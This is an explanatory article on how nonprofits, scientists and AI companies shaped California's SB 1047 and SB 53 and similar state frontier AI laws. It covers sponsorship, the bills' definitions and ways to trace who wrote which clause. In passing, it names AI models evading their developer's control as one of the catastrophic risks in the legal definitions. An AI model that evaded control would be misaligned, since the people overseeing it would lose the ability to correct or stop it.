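# How nonprofits and academics have shaped frontier AI safety legislation

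## The organisations, the bills and how a California bill becomes law

Frontier AI safety legislation is a small body of American law, almost all of it state law so far, that regulates the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. It aims to prevent large-scale disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped create, or a model escaping its developer's control. California's legislature passed the first major bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month but signed a narrower successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws.

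State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced both California bills. A few nonprofits sponsored them, which in California involves much more than endorsing them, and some of the best-known AI researchers publicly supported them. The companies that the bills would regulate also worked on the text, both directly and through trade associations.

### From idea to signature

California has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80, which sit in two-year sessions. Only a member can introduce a bill, and that member is its author. California Legislative Counsel's *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet* describes the route from there:

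1. Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel put the author's idea into bill form. The author introduces it, and the house normally waits 30 days before acting on it.
2. The rules committee sends the bill to a policy committee according to its subject. Before the hearing, staff write a public analysis, which explains the bill and typically lists the organisations for and against it. The author presents the bill, witnesses testify, and the bill advances if a majority of the committee's membership votes for it.
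3. A bill that costs the state money also goes to the Appropriations Committee, whose members can set it aside on the "suspense file" for a later hearing.
4. The full house votes. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. A bill that spends money or takes effect at once ordinarily needs 27 and 54.
5. The other house repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. If the first house refuses, a committee of three senators and three Assembly members looks for a compromise.
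6. The governor signs the bill, vetoes it, or lets it become law unsigned. He generally has 12 days to decide, or 30 at the end of a session, according to California Globe. Two thirds of each house can override a veto.

A California bill can die in the suspense file without being defeated in a floor vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists earlier California bills on AI, including two that had stopped there, SB 313 and AB 1576.

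A bill can be amended at almost any stage, and its author has the most influence over the changes. The Legislative Counsel's glossary distinguishes amendments that the author supports from "hostile" ones, which another member proposes against the author's wishes. Anyone who wants a clause changed therefore has good reason to persuade the author first. Late amendments are also why a house or committee sometimes considers the same bill twice. The Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024 and voted on it again at the end of August, after the Assembly had amended it. SB 53 returned to an Assembly policy committee on 11 September 2025, less than a week after its latest amendments. Staff cautioned in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so a list of supporters and opponents may not reflect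 their views on the latest version of a bill.

### What an outside sponsor does

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is the person or group who brought the bill to the author (Micheli, 2019). The Legislative Counsel's glossary defines a sponsor as whoever "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage".

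A group with an idea for a bill has to pitch it to a senator or Assembly member who will agree to carry it, according to Capitol Weekly. The group, now the bill's sponsor, keeps working on it until the governor acts. *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023) advises lobbyists that a sponsor and its lobbyist must in effect become an extension of the legislator's office. The sponsor is responsible for the bill, unlike an ordinary supporter, who can send a letter and move on.

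Outside sponsorship is common. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) used committee analyses from 1993 to 2014 to identify California bills with a sponsor from outside the legislature. These made up 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when she matched them with otherwise similar bills. But matching only accounts for measured differences, and groups may simply be good at picking bills that can win. She also found that legislators carry fewer group-sponsored bills as they gain experience, which fits the idea that sponsors supply knowledge and labour that newer members lack.

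Critics in the press complain, in Micheli's summary, that legislators and their staff do not fully understand the sponsored bills they carry. No state law requires legislators to list outside sponsors, but by strong custom they do, even when the name is awkward. For example, the analysis of one bill from the 2001–02 session lists the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company. The listing is therefore decent evidence of who brought a bill forward, but much weaker evidence of who wrote any particular clause in the final text.

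### The groups, the scientists and the companies

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco research nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. In 2023 it organised a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A separate legal body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored SB 1047. Cause IQ, which summarises nonprofits' tax filings, reports that the Action Fund was formed in July 2023 and had two employees that year. The Action Fund now says its purpose is to keep American leadership in AI and guard against AI-related threats to national security.

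Tax law is the reason for having two bodies. The Center is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what it does. A charity can choose to replace that vague test with a cap on its lobbying spending, which starts at 20% of its first $500,000 of annual charitable spending and never exceeds $1 million a year. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption. An organisation under section 501(c)(4), such as the Action Fund, may lobby without limit in pursuit of its social purpose, but its donors get no deduction. It can also keep their names private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that this is a problem when such groups pass money on to election committees. People often confuse the two bodies. For example, the Senate Judiciary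 Committee's analysis names the Action Fund as the sponsor of SB 1047 on one page and the Center on another.

Encode sponsored both California bills. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, as a youth-led group called Encode Justice, according to KQED's *Meet the 19-Year-Old From Silicon Valley Leading the Youth-Led Charge on AI*. It is now a professional advocacy organisation and lists a team of ten, most of them in Washington, with a director of California policy in Sacramento.

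Economic Security California Action, which also sponsored both bills, had a background in economic policy. Its main interest was CalCompute, a provision in both bills for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. When the Senate passed SB 1047, Economic Security California Action (2024) put CalCompute directly under the headline of its press release. It argued to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold market power through their control of access to the cloud computing and large models that smaller firms need. This concern is different from the worry about engineered pandemics, and it shows that sponsors of the same bill can want different parts of it.

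The Secure AI Project, an AI policy nonprofit, joined Encode and Economic Security California Action as a sponsor of SB 53. The Action Fund was no longer a sponsor.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the scientists named most often in the campaign. Both did founding work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and hold the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. California Compute, a coalition that promotes CalCompute, lists them among the notable supporters of SB 1047. Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of nearly 100 experts. The Assembly committee's staff relied heavily on that report to explain the risks behind SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Wiener's office revised SB 53 to fit the group's report more closely.

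The most relevant frontier developers here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which did not all take the same position. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. Meta and OpenAI spoke favourably of it after Newsom signed it, though neither openly championed it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

Trade associations have been blunter than the developers. The main ones involved are TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the California Chamber of Commerce. Lima-Strong notes that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the frontier developers, urged Newsom to veto SB 53. The committees' lists of supporters and opponents show the same pattern. In April 2024 nine industry associations formally opposed SB 1047 before the Senate Judiciary Committee, and none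 of the four developers was listed on either side. In September 2025 Anthropic was listed as a supporter of SB 53, and again none of the four was listed as an opponent. A company's absence from these lists is weak evidence of its position, because an association may have been arguing its case.

### Frontier model, catastrophic risk, safety framework

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total (a one followed by 26 zeros). A computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the minimum size covered by SB 1047's rules for clusters, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach that total at its theoretical maximum speed. Lawmakers use the amount of computation because they can specify it in advance, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for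 "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover job losses, bias or deepfakes, however much harm they do. SB 1047, as it stood in April 2024, was instead based on "hazardous capabilities" in the model itself, with a threshold of $500 million for damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own.

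A safety framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing these risks. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish one, follow it and review it every year. The law does not set a standard for the plan, so the company writes its own rules, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking them. SB 1047 was stricter. Its April 2024 version required a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities to be able to shut the model down, and barred the developer from training the model at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

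### The main bills

In New York and Illinois, a bill's "sponsor" is a legislator, as in Congress, so for those states the table lists the outside group that says it helped pass the law. An empty cell means the name is unconfirmed, though someone may have filled the role.

| Bill | Author | Outside sponsors | Outcome | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Scott Wiener | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Safeguards and testing before the training and release of the largest models |
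| SB 53, California | Scott Wiener | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | Encode (helped to pass it) | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Published safety measures, and incident reports within 72 hours |
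| SB 315, Illinois | | Encode (helped to pass it) | Governor JB Pritzker signed it in 2026 | Independent audits of developers' safety practices |
| SB 813, California | Jerry McNerney | | Introduced in February 2025 | Independent expert bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices |
| AB 1405, California | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | | Introduced in February 2025 | State enrolment and conduct rules for AI auditors |

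Encode counts the three signed laws among its wins. OpenAI, which Encode wants regulated, also speaks well of them. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) treats their shared elements as the core of a de facto national standard. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did. On that account, the nonprofits won a legal duty to do what the companies had already chosen to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly finds that modest bills resembling industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. But companies can drop a voluntary practice when competition tightens, and a statute also binds companies that never liked it. The signed texts alone cannot settle who deserves the credit or the blame,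 because they don't show which parts exist because of outsiders and which because of the companies they regulate.

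## How to establish who shaped a bill's text

A researcher can work out who put a clause into a bill, or got one taken out, by comparing what people asked for with what changed afterwards. Much of the material for the California bills is public. The state keeps each version, committee staff explain the amendments, and many of the letters from companies and groups are available.

### Tracing a clause from request to final text

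1. Collect every dated version of the bill, from its introduction to the enrolled text, which is the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. The legislature's website has them.

2. Read the committee analyses, which explain what each round of amendments does and sometimes why. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June 2024, also reprints the bill with the committee's changes marked. Read that part on the original page. Copying it into another program strips out the strike-throughs, so deleted and new words run together.

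3. Collect the position letters. Staff list who took a position but seldom reprint the letters, so copies usually come from the senders or from journalists. Look for the author's own letters too. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to Senator Wiener on 2 August 2024 in reply to a letter he had sent a month earlier about its public criticism of SB 1047.

4. Give each request its own row in a table, with its date, the party that made it and the clause it concerns. One letter can fill many rows. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024 with fifteen bullet points of proposed changes, some of which contain more than one request.

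5. Compare each request with the next version of the bill and mark it as adopted, partly adopted or refused. Decide what will count as "partly" before starting, because otherwise it is easy to be generous to one side.

6. Check whether the change survived to the final text. In July 2025, for example, an Assembly committee added independent audits to SB 53, and by September they had gone.

Comparing versions is difficult because a committee can act on a party's objection without giving the party what it wanted. The table should therefore record the outcome a party wanted as well as the clause it complained about. In early June 2024, SB 1047 had a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a planned model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected that developers had to make this judgement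 before training the model, when they had nothing to test. The Assembly privacy committee quoted the objection and abolished the exemption, so every developer of a model large enough to fall under the bill now had to assess its risks. CalChamber got more of what it wanted on the bill's shutdown requirement. It had argued that developers could not be responsible for copies of open models in other people's hands, and the committee excluded copies outside the developer's control.

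### How strong is the evidence?

The finished table shows which changes followed which requests. Whether a request caused a change is a further question, and the evidence for that comes in roughly three grades:

- A matching change. A party asked for something and a later version contains it. This is the weakest grade, since the author may have had other reasons.
- A change that only one party asked for. This is stronger, particularly if the wording or the number is unusual. But it is also a claim about what everyone else did not ask for, so it needs a search through all the other letters.
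- An admission by the author. This is the strongest, because the author decides which amendments to accept. It should name both the party and the clause.

Many official statements only partly disclose who shaped a bill. In September 2025 an analysis by the Assembly privacy committee's staff listed 13 ways in which SB 53 had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". This is good evidence that the opponents together won those changes. But the analysis named five associations that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, and it did not identify which opponent won which change.

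Even an author's clear admission of outside help needs some caution, because crediting a company makes the bill look moderate and crediting scientists makes it look well founded. A group's claims about its own influence deserve even less weight, because donors and members like to hear about victories.

It is easier to show that a party failed to change a bill than that it succeeded. If a company asked for a change and the final text doesn't contain it, the company lost on that point, whatever anyone said in private. Rejected requests are therefore the most reliable entries in the table, although a party may ask for things it never expected to get.

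### Four research methods and their weaknesses

Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and each of their main methods has a well-known flaw.

Process tracing reconstructs a single decision step by step and tests each explanation against the documents. David Collier set out the tests in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), building on earlier work by Stephen Van Evera. An explanation that fails a "hoop" test is ruled out, but passing proves little. For example, a company's letter cannot have caused a change that came before it. A "smoking gun", such as an email in which the bill author's staff accept a company's wording, is strong evidence, but failing to find one does not refute the explanation. The method relies on internal records that few outsiders see, and a researcher who already has a story in mind can usually find documents to fit it.

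Preference attainment compares what each group wanted with what it got. Unlike process tracing, it works across hundreds of bills. However, Andreas Dür pointed out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) that a group can get what it wants for reasons unrelated to its lobbying. The results also depend on how the researcher weights the requests. A simple count would give Anthropic's request to change the incident-reporting deadline, which it put last in a list of "minor changes", the same weight as its request to drop a proposed state agency.

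Text-reuse detection uses software to find passages that two documents share. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015), by John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp, used an algorithm from genetics to trace parts of the 2010 Affordable Care Act to earlier bills in Congress. The method can flag standard legal phrases as borrowing, and it misses ideas that a drafter has reworded. It works particularly poorly for frontier AI safety bills because so many of the companies' requests were for deletions, which leave no text to match.

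In a reputational survey, researchers ask well-informed people who has influence. Floyd Hunter used one to study Atlanta's leaders in *Community Power Structure* (1953). Raymond Wolfinger objected in *Reputation and Reality in the Study of "Community Power"* (1960) that such surveys measure opinions about power, and that someone may be powerful on one issue and irrelevant on another. A survey about AI bills would probably favour famous people such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whether or not they had changed the text.

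Dür recommended combining methods, and the procedure above does so modestly. It scores requests as in preference attainment, then requires the dates and admissions needed for process tracing.

### Where the tracing goes wrong

Several parties often make the same argument, and if it persuades someone, it is usually impossible to divide the credit among them. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) endorsed concerns that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, had already raised in a letter to Wiener. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited Lofgren's letter when it wrote to Newsom.

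An author may also make concessions before anyone asks for them. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. When Wiener's office wrote the July 2025 version of SB 53, it left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The opposition to SB 1047 and its veto may well be why, but a table of requests made on SB 53 would not show this, because opponents had no such clause to object to in that draft. Attributing every edit to outside influence is the opposite mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded one amendment to SB 1047 that removed the words "in 2024", which an earlier round of drafting had left in by accident.

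Private meetings leave even less of a record. In its letter, OpenAI thanked Wiener for his staff's engagement "over the last several months" but proposed no specific changes to the bill's wording. The letter alone doesn't show whether OpenAI requested any during those months.

Trade associations can speak for members that stay silent, but an association's letter does not establish any one member's position. A researcher should attribute the letter's requests to the association, and to a member company only if it has adopted the same position itself.

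Secondary sources also contain errors. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) sorts prominent supporters and opponents of SB 1047 into "Pro" and "Con", and wrongly lists OpenAI under "Pro". OpenAI headed its letter of 21 August 2024 "OPPOSE", and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed it. The letter is almost certainly genuine, since OpenAI emailed it to a news site, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024) reported the company's position on 23 August, more than a month before the veto that the paper also discusses.

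The mistake affects the paper's argument. Chun and colleagues wrote that large corporations were roughly split over the bill, and their table lists OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and Meta and Google on the other. Moving OpenAI to the correct column makes the split three to one. Anthropic's placement is also doubtful, because in July the company had promised support only if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, and a two-column table can't show a conditional position.

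The same table also misnames the bill's author as Anthony Wiener and wrongly lists Nancy Pelosi as a senator. According to the paper's main text, legislators removed the requirement for cloud providers to check their customers, but that requirement is still in section 22604 of the enrolled bill. A secondary source is more useful when its editors are open about its limits. For example, AGORA, a research database of AI laws, has an entry titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, with a notice that its summary still awaits a second editor's review and a link to the official text.

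### A worked example: 72 hours or 15 days

SB 1047 required developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for 15 days, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, has a 15-day deadline. It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic got its way. The dated record is more complicated:

| Date | Document | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
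| 5 June 2024 | SB 1047 | 72 hours | Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency |
| 18 June 2024 | SB 1047 with committee amendments | 72 hours | Frontier Model Division |
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic's letter | 15 days requested | |
| 28–29 August 2024 | SB 1047 as both houses passed it | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 | 15 days | Attorney General |
| 16 July 2025 | SB 53 with committee amendments | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Attorney General, or law enforcement for an imminent threat |
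| 5 September 2025 | SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for an imminent risk |

Section 22603(g) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still has the 72-hour deadline, so the legislature refused Anthropic's request to change it. This was probably not an oversight, because someone edited the clause after Anthropic's letter arrived and left the deadline alone. The Frontier Model Division was still in the bill when Anthropic wrote, but by the end of August the reports were to go to the Attorney General instead.

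For SB 53, the dates narrow down who could have made the change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the 8 July text as already having the 15-day deadline, and the committee's amendments on 16 July only added the 24-hour duty. The longer deadline was therefore added before the committee amended the bill, while Wiener and the bill's sponsors were preparing the text.

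OpenAI's letter does not mention the deadline, and neither do the CalChamber objections that committee staff quoted in June 2024. This is too little evidence to conclude that only Anthropic wanted 15 days, because staff quote only parts of the letters they receive, and other companies or associations could have raised the deadline in a meeting.

The 15-day deadline is also too common to show that the text came from Anthropic. The European Union's AI Act, published eleven days before Anthropic's letter, gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents. American drug makers have the same period to report serious and unexpected side effects. Anyone drafting SB 53 could have borrowed the figure from either, and Anthropic may have done so too. Still, 15 days was a choice, since New York's RAISE Act, signed three months after SB 53, has a 72-hour deadline.

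The two bills also require developers to report different incidents. SB 1047 covered events that "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model or the failure of important safety controls. In SB 53's September text, most of the reportable incidents must already have caused death or injury, so a theft that hurt nobody would not count. Anthropic had argued that a 72-hour deadline was too short and more likely to distract the people dealing with an incident than to help, but SB 53 gives developers only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

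Anthropic's request should be recorded as "refused" for SB 1047 and "partly adopted, a year later" for SB 53, with the weakest grade of evidence for Anthropic's influence on the later bill. The 15-day figure quite plausibly came from Anthropic's letter. Anthropic had sent Wiener a copy, and he had good reason to want a frontier developer's support for his second attempt, which Anthropic gave him by September 2025. But crediting Anthropic with the change would require a letter in which it repeated the request for SB 53, or a statement from Wiener's office or one of the sponsors about where the 15 days came from.

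## Drafting and sponsoring SB 1047

Scott Wiener took up AI safety because people in San Francisco asked him to. He recalled on the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that some of them worked at AI companies and others had founded startups. They invited him to a series of dinners and salons, where guests worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the companies. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported SB 1047, quotes a New York Times description of the "A.I. salons" that Wiener attended in 2023 with young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers. Some of the early pressure for the bill therefore came from employees of AI companies.

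In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, points to Wiener's earlier work on housing. By the time California YIMBY sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, it had received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation tied to the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. Wiener's housing allies and the AI safety groups therefore shared a funder, but this doesn't show that anyone in the housing campaign talked to him about AI.

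### SB 294, the outline

On 13 September 2023 Wiener announced SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do but creates no duties. TIME reported that it was less than three pages long. The bill did not specify how much computing power would bring a model under its rules, and Wiener told the magazine that no state agency was ready to enforce them.

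The press release *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names one organisation that he had consulted, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe. It mentions none of the three groups that later sponsored SB 1047.

Wiener says he texted a link to the outline to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, and got very little feedback. He also says that before introducing SB 1047 he sent a draft to people who later opposed it, and that some of them thought it looked reasonable. He would not name them, so nobody can check this claim. But Ball, who disagrees with him about nearly everything else, also writes that legislators turned to AI safety groups early on partly because nobody else showed up.

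SB 1047 followed on 7 February 2024. Most of its parts were already in the outline:

| Part of the bill | SB 294, as announced | SB 1047, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Based on computing power, amount left open | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance |
| Safety framework | Developers disclose their tests and planned responses | A detailed written protocol, which developers must follow |
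| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to shut a model down promptly |
| Regulator | An undecided reviewing body | A new Frontier Model Division |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks on the largest orders | Identity checks, with records kept for seven years |
| Liability | "Strong liability" for failing to take precautions | Lawsuits by the Attorney General, with penalties tied to a model's cost |
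| CalCompute | Included | Included, once the state funds it |

### The bill as introduced

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was then called, centres on a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The duties followed in order:

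1. Before training a model above the threshold, the developer decided whether it could make the determination. It could do so if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than one already cleared, or than a smaller model that was plainly harmless. It then certified its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury.
2. A developer that could not make the determination had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
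3. After training, the developer tested the model and could make the determination then.
4. If the model still did not pass, the developer had to add safeguards before releasing it, and could not release it while an unreasonable risk remained. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year.

The protocol had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and state what would trigger a shutdown. The tests had to account for later modification, because a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data).

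A "full shutdown" meant stopping every copy and derivative of the model on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying whose custody mattered. Wiener later insisted that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had released a model openly, but the February wording could be read to mean that it continued.

The Frontier Model Division would be part of the state's Department of Technology and charge developers fees to cover its costs. It would review their certifications, issue safety standards, and accredit outside bodies to certify that developers met those standards. It would also appoint a committee to advise the governor on when AI might justify a state of emergency.

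The bill required cloud providers to collect a customer's identity, payment details, internet addresses and business purpose whenever the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Providers also had to be able to shut down a covered model promptly in an emergency. The bill required both cloud providers and frontier developers to publish uniform prices.

Only the Attorney General could enforce these rules in court. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could order the developer to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill as introduced did not attach that condition to the penalties, so developers could be penalized before any harm occurred.

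### Did Dan Hendrycks write it?

The claim that an outside group wrote SB 1047 comes mainly from Pirate Wires, a technology news site, which published two versions of the claim in 2024. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, wrote that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety "helped draft the bill". Ball went further, calling Hendrycks the bill's intellectual driving force and writing that he and the Center had drafted it "in all but name".

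Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener had looked for organisations to help turn his outline into detailed legislation. Calvin said the three sponsors put "additional technical meat on the bones", while Wiener was closely involved in the details and wanted to be sure he understood and agreed with the approach. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, cites anonymous sources who supported the bill in reporting that it owes "much of its specifics" to the sponsors. The blog also credits Hendrycks's organisation with technical expertise, but presents this as a guess ("I imagine").

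Ball's stronger version of the claim has much less evidence. He cites the Center's role as a sponsor, its funding and a remark by Calvin about why the Action Fund exists, but no draft, email or witness to the drafting. He also writes that earlier in 2024 the Center had proposed strict regulation of models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which weakens his claim because the threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher. If he describes the proposal correctly, the Center either did not get its way on the most basic question in the bill or moderated its demands before drafting began.

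In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published that May while online criticism of the bill was growing, Wiener wrote that "my team and I designed" the framework. He listed three ideas from major voices in AI that he had personally rejected: automatic liability for damage, a state licence for releasing a frontier model, and a right for any member of the public to sue. The bill contained none of them, which supports his claim to have had the last word. He also credited academics and companies large and small with heavy input, without naming any, but did not mention the sponsors. That omission makes his office look more independent than it was, although his office had named all three sponsors in its press release for the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

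Part of the disagreement is over what "draft" means. A sponsor can supply most of a bill's substance and still leave the final wording to the Legislative Counsel's lawyers. Most likely, Wiener set the outline and its limits, and the sponsors, with the Action Fund prominent among them, worked out much of the technical detail. Calvin admitted outside help but didn't attribute any clause to the Action Fund, let alone to Hendrycks personally. Early drafts with the sponsors' comments would settle much more about who contributed what.

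It is also unclear when the Center got involved. Gorrell quotes Calvin as saying that the Center set up the Action Fund "partially" because Wiener had contacted it and it wanted to do more direct policy work. The Action Fund dates from July 2023, two months before SB 294. But Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener got in touch after publishing the outline. Both statements can be true if Wiener spoke to the Center in the first half of 2023 and returned in the autumn to recruit a sponsor. In that case, the Center may also have influenced SB 294, which would mean the table above understates its contribution.

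Gorrell's main accusation was that Gray Swan, an AI safety company Hendrycks had co-founded, was well placed to sell the audits that the bill would require. Gray Swan (2024) replied that it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements, and it described Hendrycks as an adviser. According to Ball, Hendrycks then announced that he would divest. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of the shares he gave up at about $20 million. Hendrycks did have a conflict of interest while he held the shares, since even the February text would have created some demand for outside auditors and certifiers. The conflict is evidence about his incentives but not about who wrote the bill's clauses.

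### What the other two sponsors contributed

Economic Security California Action is the only sponsor that these accounts credit with a specific part of the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group came up with CalCompute, and "apparently" someone made a deal to combine its wish list with that of the AI safety groups. The group's statement in the SB 1047 press release fits this account because it covers only corporate dominance and public access to computing.

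But CalCompute was already in SB 294, so if the group proposed the idea, they must have been working with Wiener before September 2023, earlier than Calvin's account suggests. Wiener's office wrote that CalCompute built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. The group may well have brought Stanford's idea to Wiener, which would make both accounts right. The price-transparency clause also fits the group's concern with market power, though nobody has said who asked for it.

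Encode Justice's founder, Sneha Revanur, welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill", but no account connects the group to a specific clause. Its best-documented contribution was to the campaign for the bill. It recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as supporters, according to a piece by Ball that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

### What the drafters borrowed

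SB 1047's computing threshold came from President Biden's executive order on AI. SB 294 had left the number blank in September 2023. Biden signed the order the next month, and in February 2024 SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed that the order required developers to report to the federal government above the same threshold. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reported that Wiener said his bill drew heavily on the order. Calvin said that the bill's list of dangers also drew heavily on it: weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks and AI systems that evade human control.

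Wiener also gave the committee a technical reason for the threshold. The largest models so far had probably taken about 10^25 operations to train, and tests on them showed warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. A threshold ten times higher would cover the next generation of models but no existing ones.

Many of the bill's duties came from developers' own voluntary commitments. Calvin described the bill as putting these commitments into law, and he mentioned the ones made at the White House and in Seoul. Only the White House commitments, which leading developers made in July 2023, could have influenced the text as introduced, because the Seoul summit took place in May 2024, three months after Wiener introduced the bill. In its press release for SB 1047, Wiener's office noted that several Californian developers had already committed to cybersecurity protections and safety evaluations,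 and it gave the same two precautions as its examples of what the bill would require.

The origin of the safety framework is less clear. In announcing SB 294, Wiener's office wrote that AI labs would have to practise "responsible scaling". ARC is a more likely source for this than Anthropic, which published the first version of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, six days after Wiener's announcement. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, said in Wiener's press release that California should require labs to have clear policies for spotting early signs of dangerous capabilities and reacting to them, which is a fair description of a safety framework. So a nonprofit may have given the legislature this idea before any company had a published policy to copy.

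### Influence without lobbying

Basing the bill on companies' existing safety practices gave the companies influence over it before they had asked for anything. Wiener wanted duties that developers could clearly meet, and the easiest way to show that a duty is feasible is to point to a company already performing it. In his May 2024 letter, he argued that companies' existing testing would "substantially meet" the bill's requirements. This approach makes a bill easier to defend, but it also makes existing practice the starting point. Anything stricter needs its own justification, and a precaution that no company has tried is hard to defend as practical.

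SB 1047 also tied developers' legal duties to the companies' future practices. Developers had to follow all "covered guidance", which included the safety practices and testing procedures of "developers of comparable models". A risk counted as foreseeable once any comparable developer had identified it. The Frontier Model Division was to propose jury instructions for lawsuits brought by people injured by a model, and these had to take into account whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than its competitors'.

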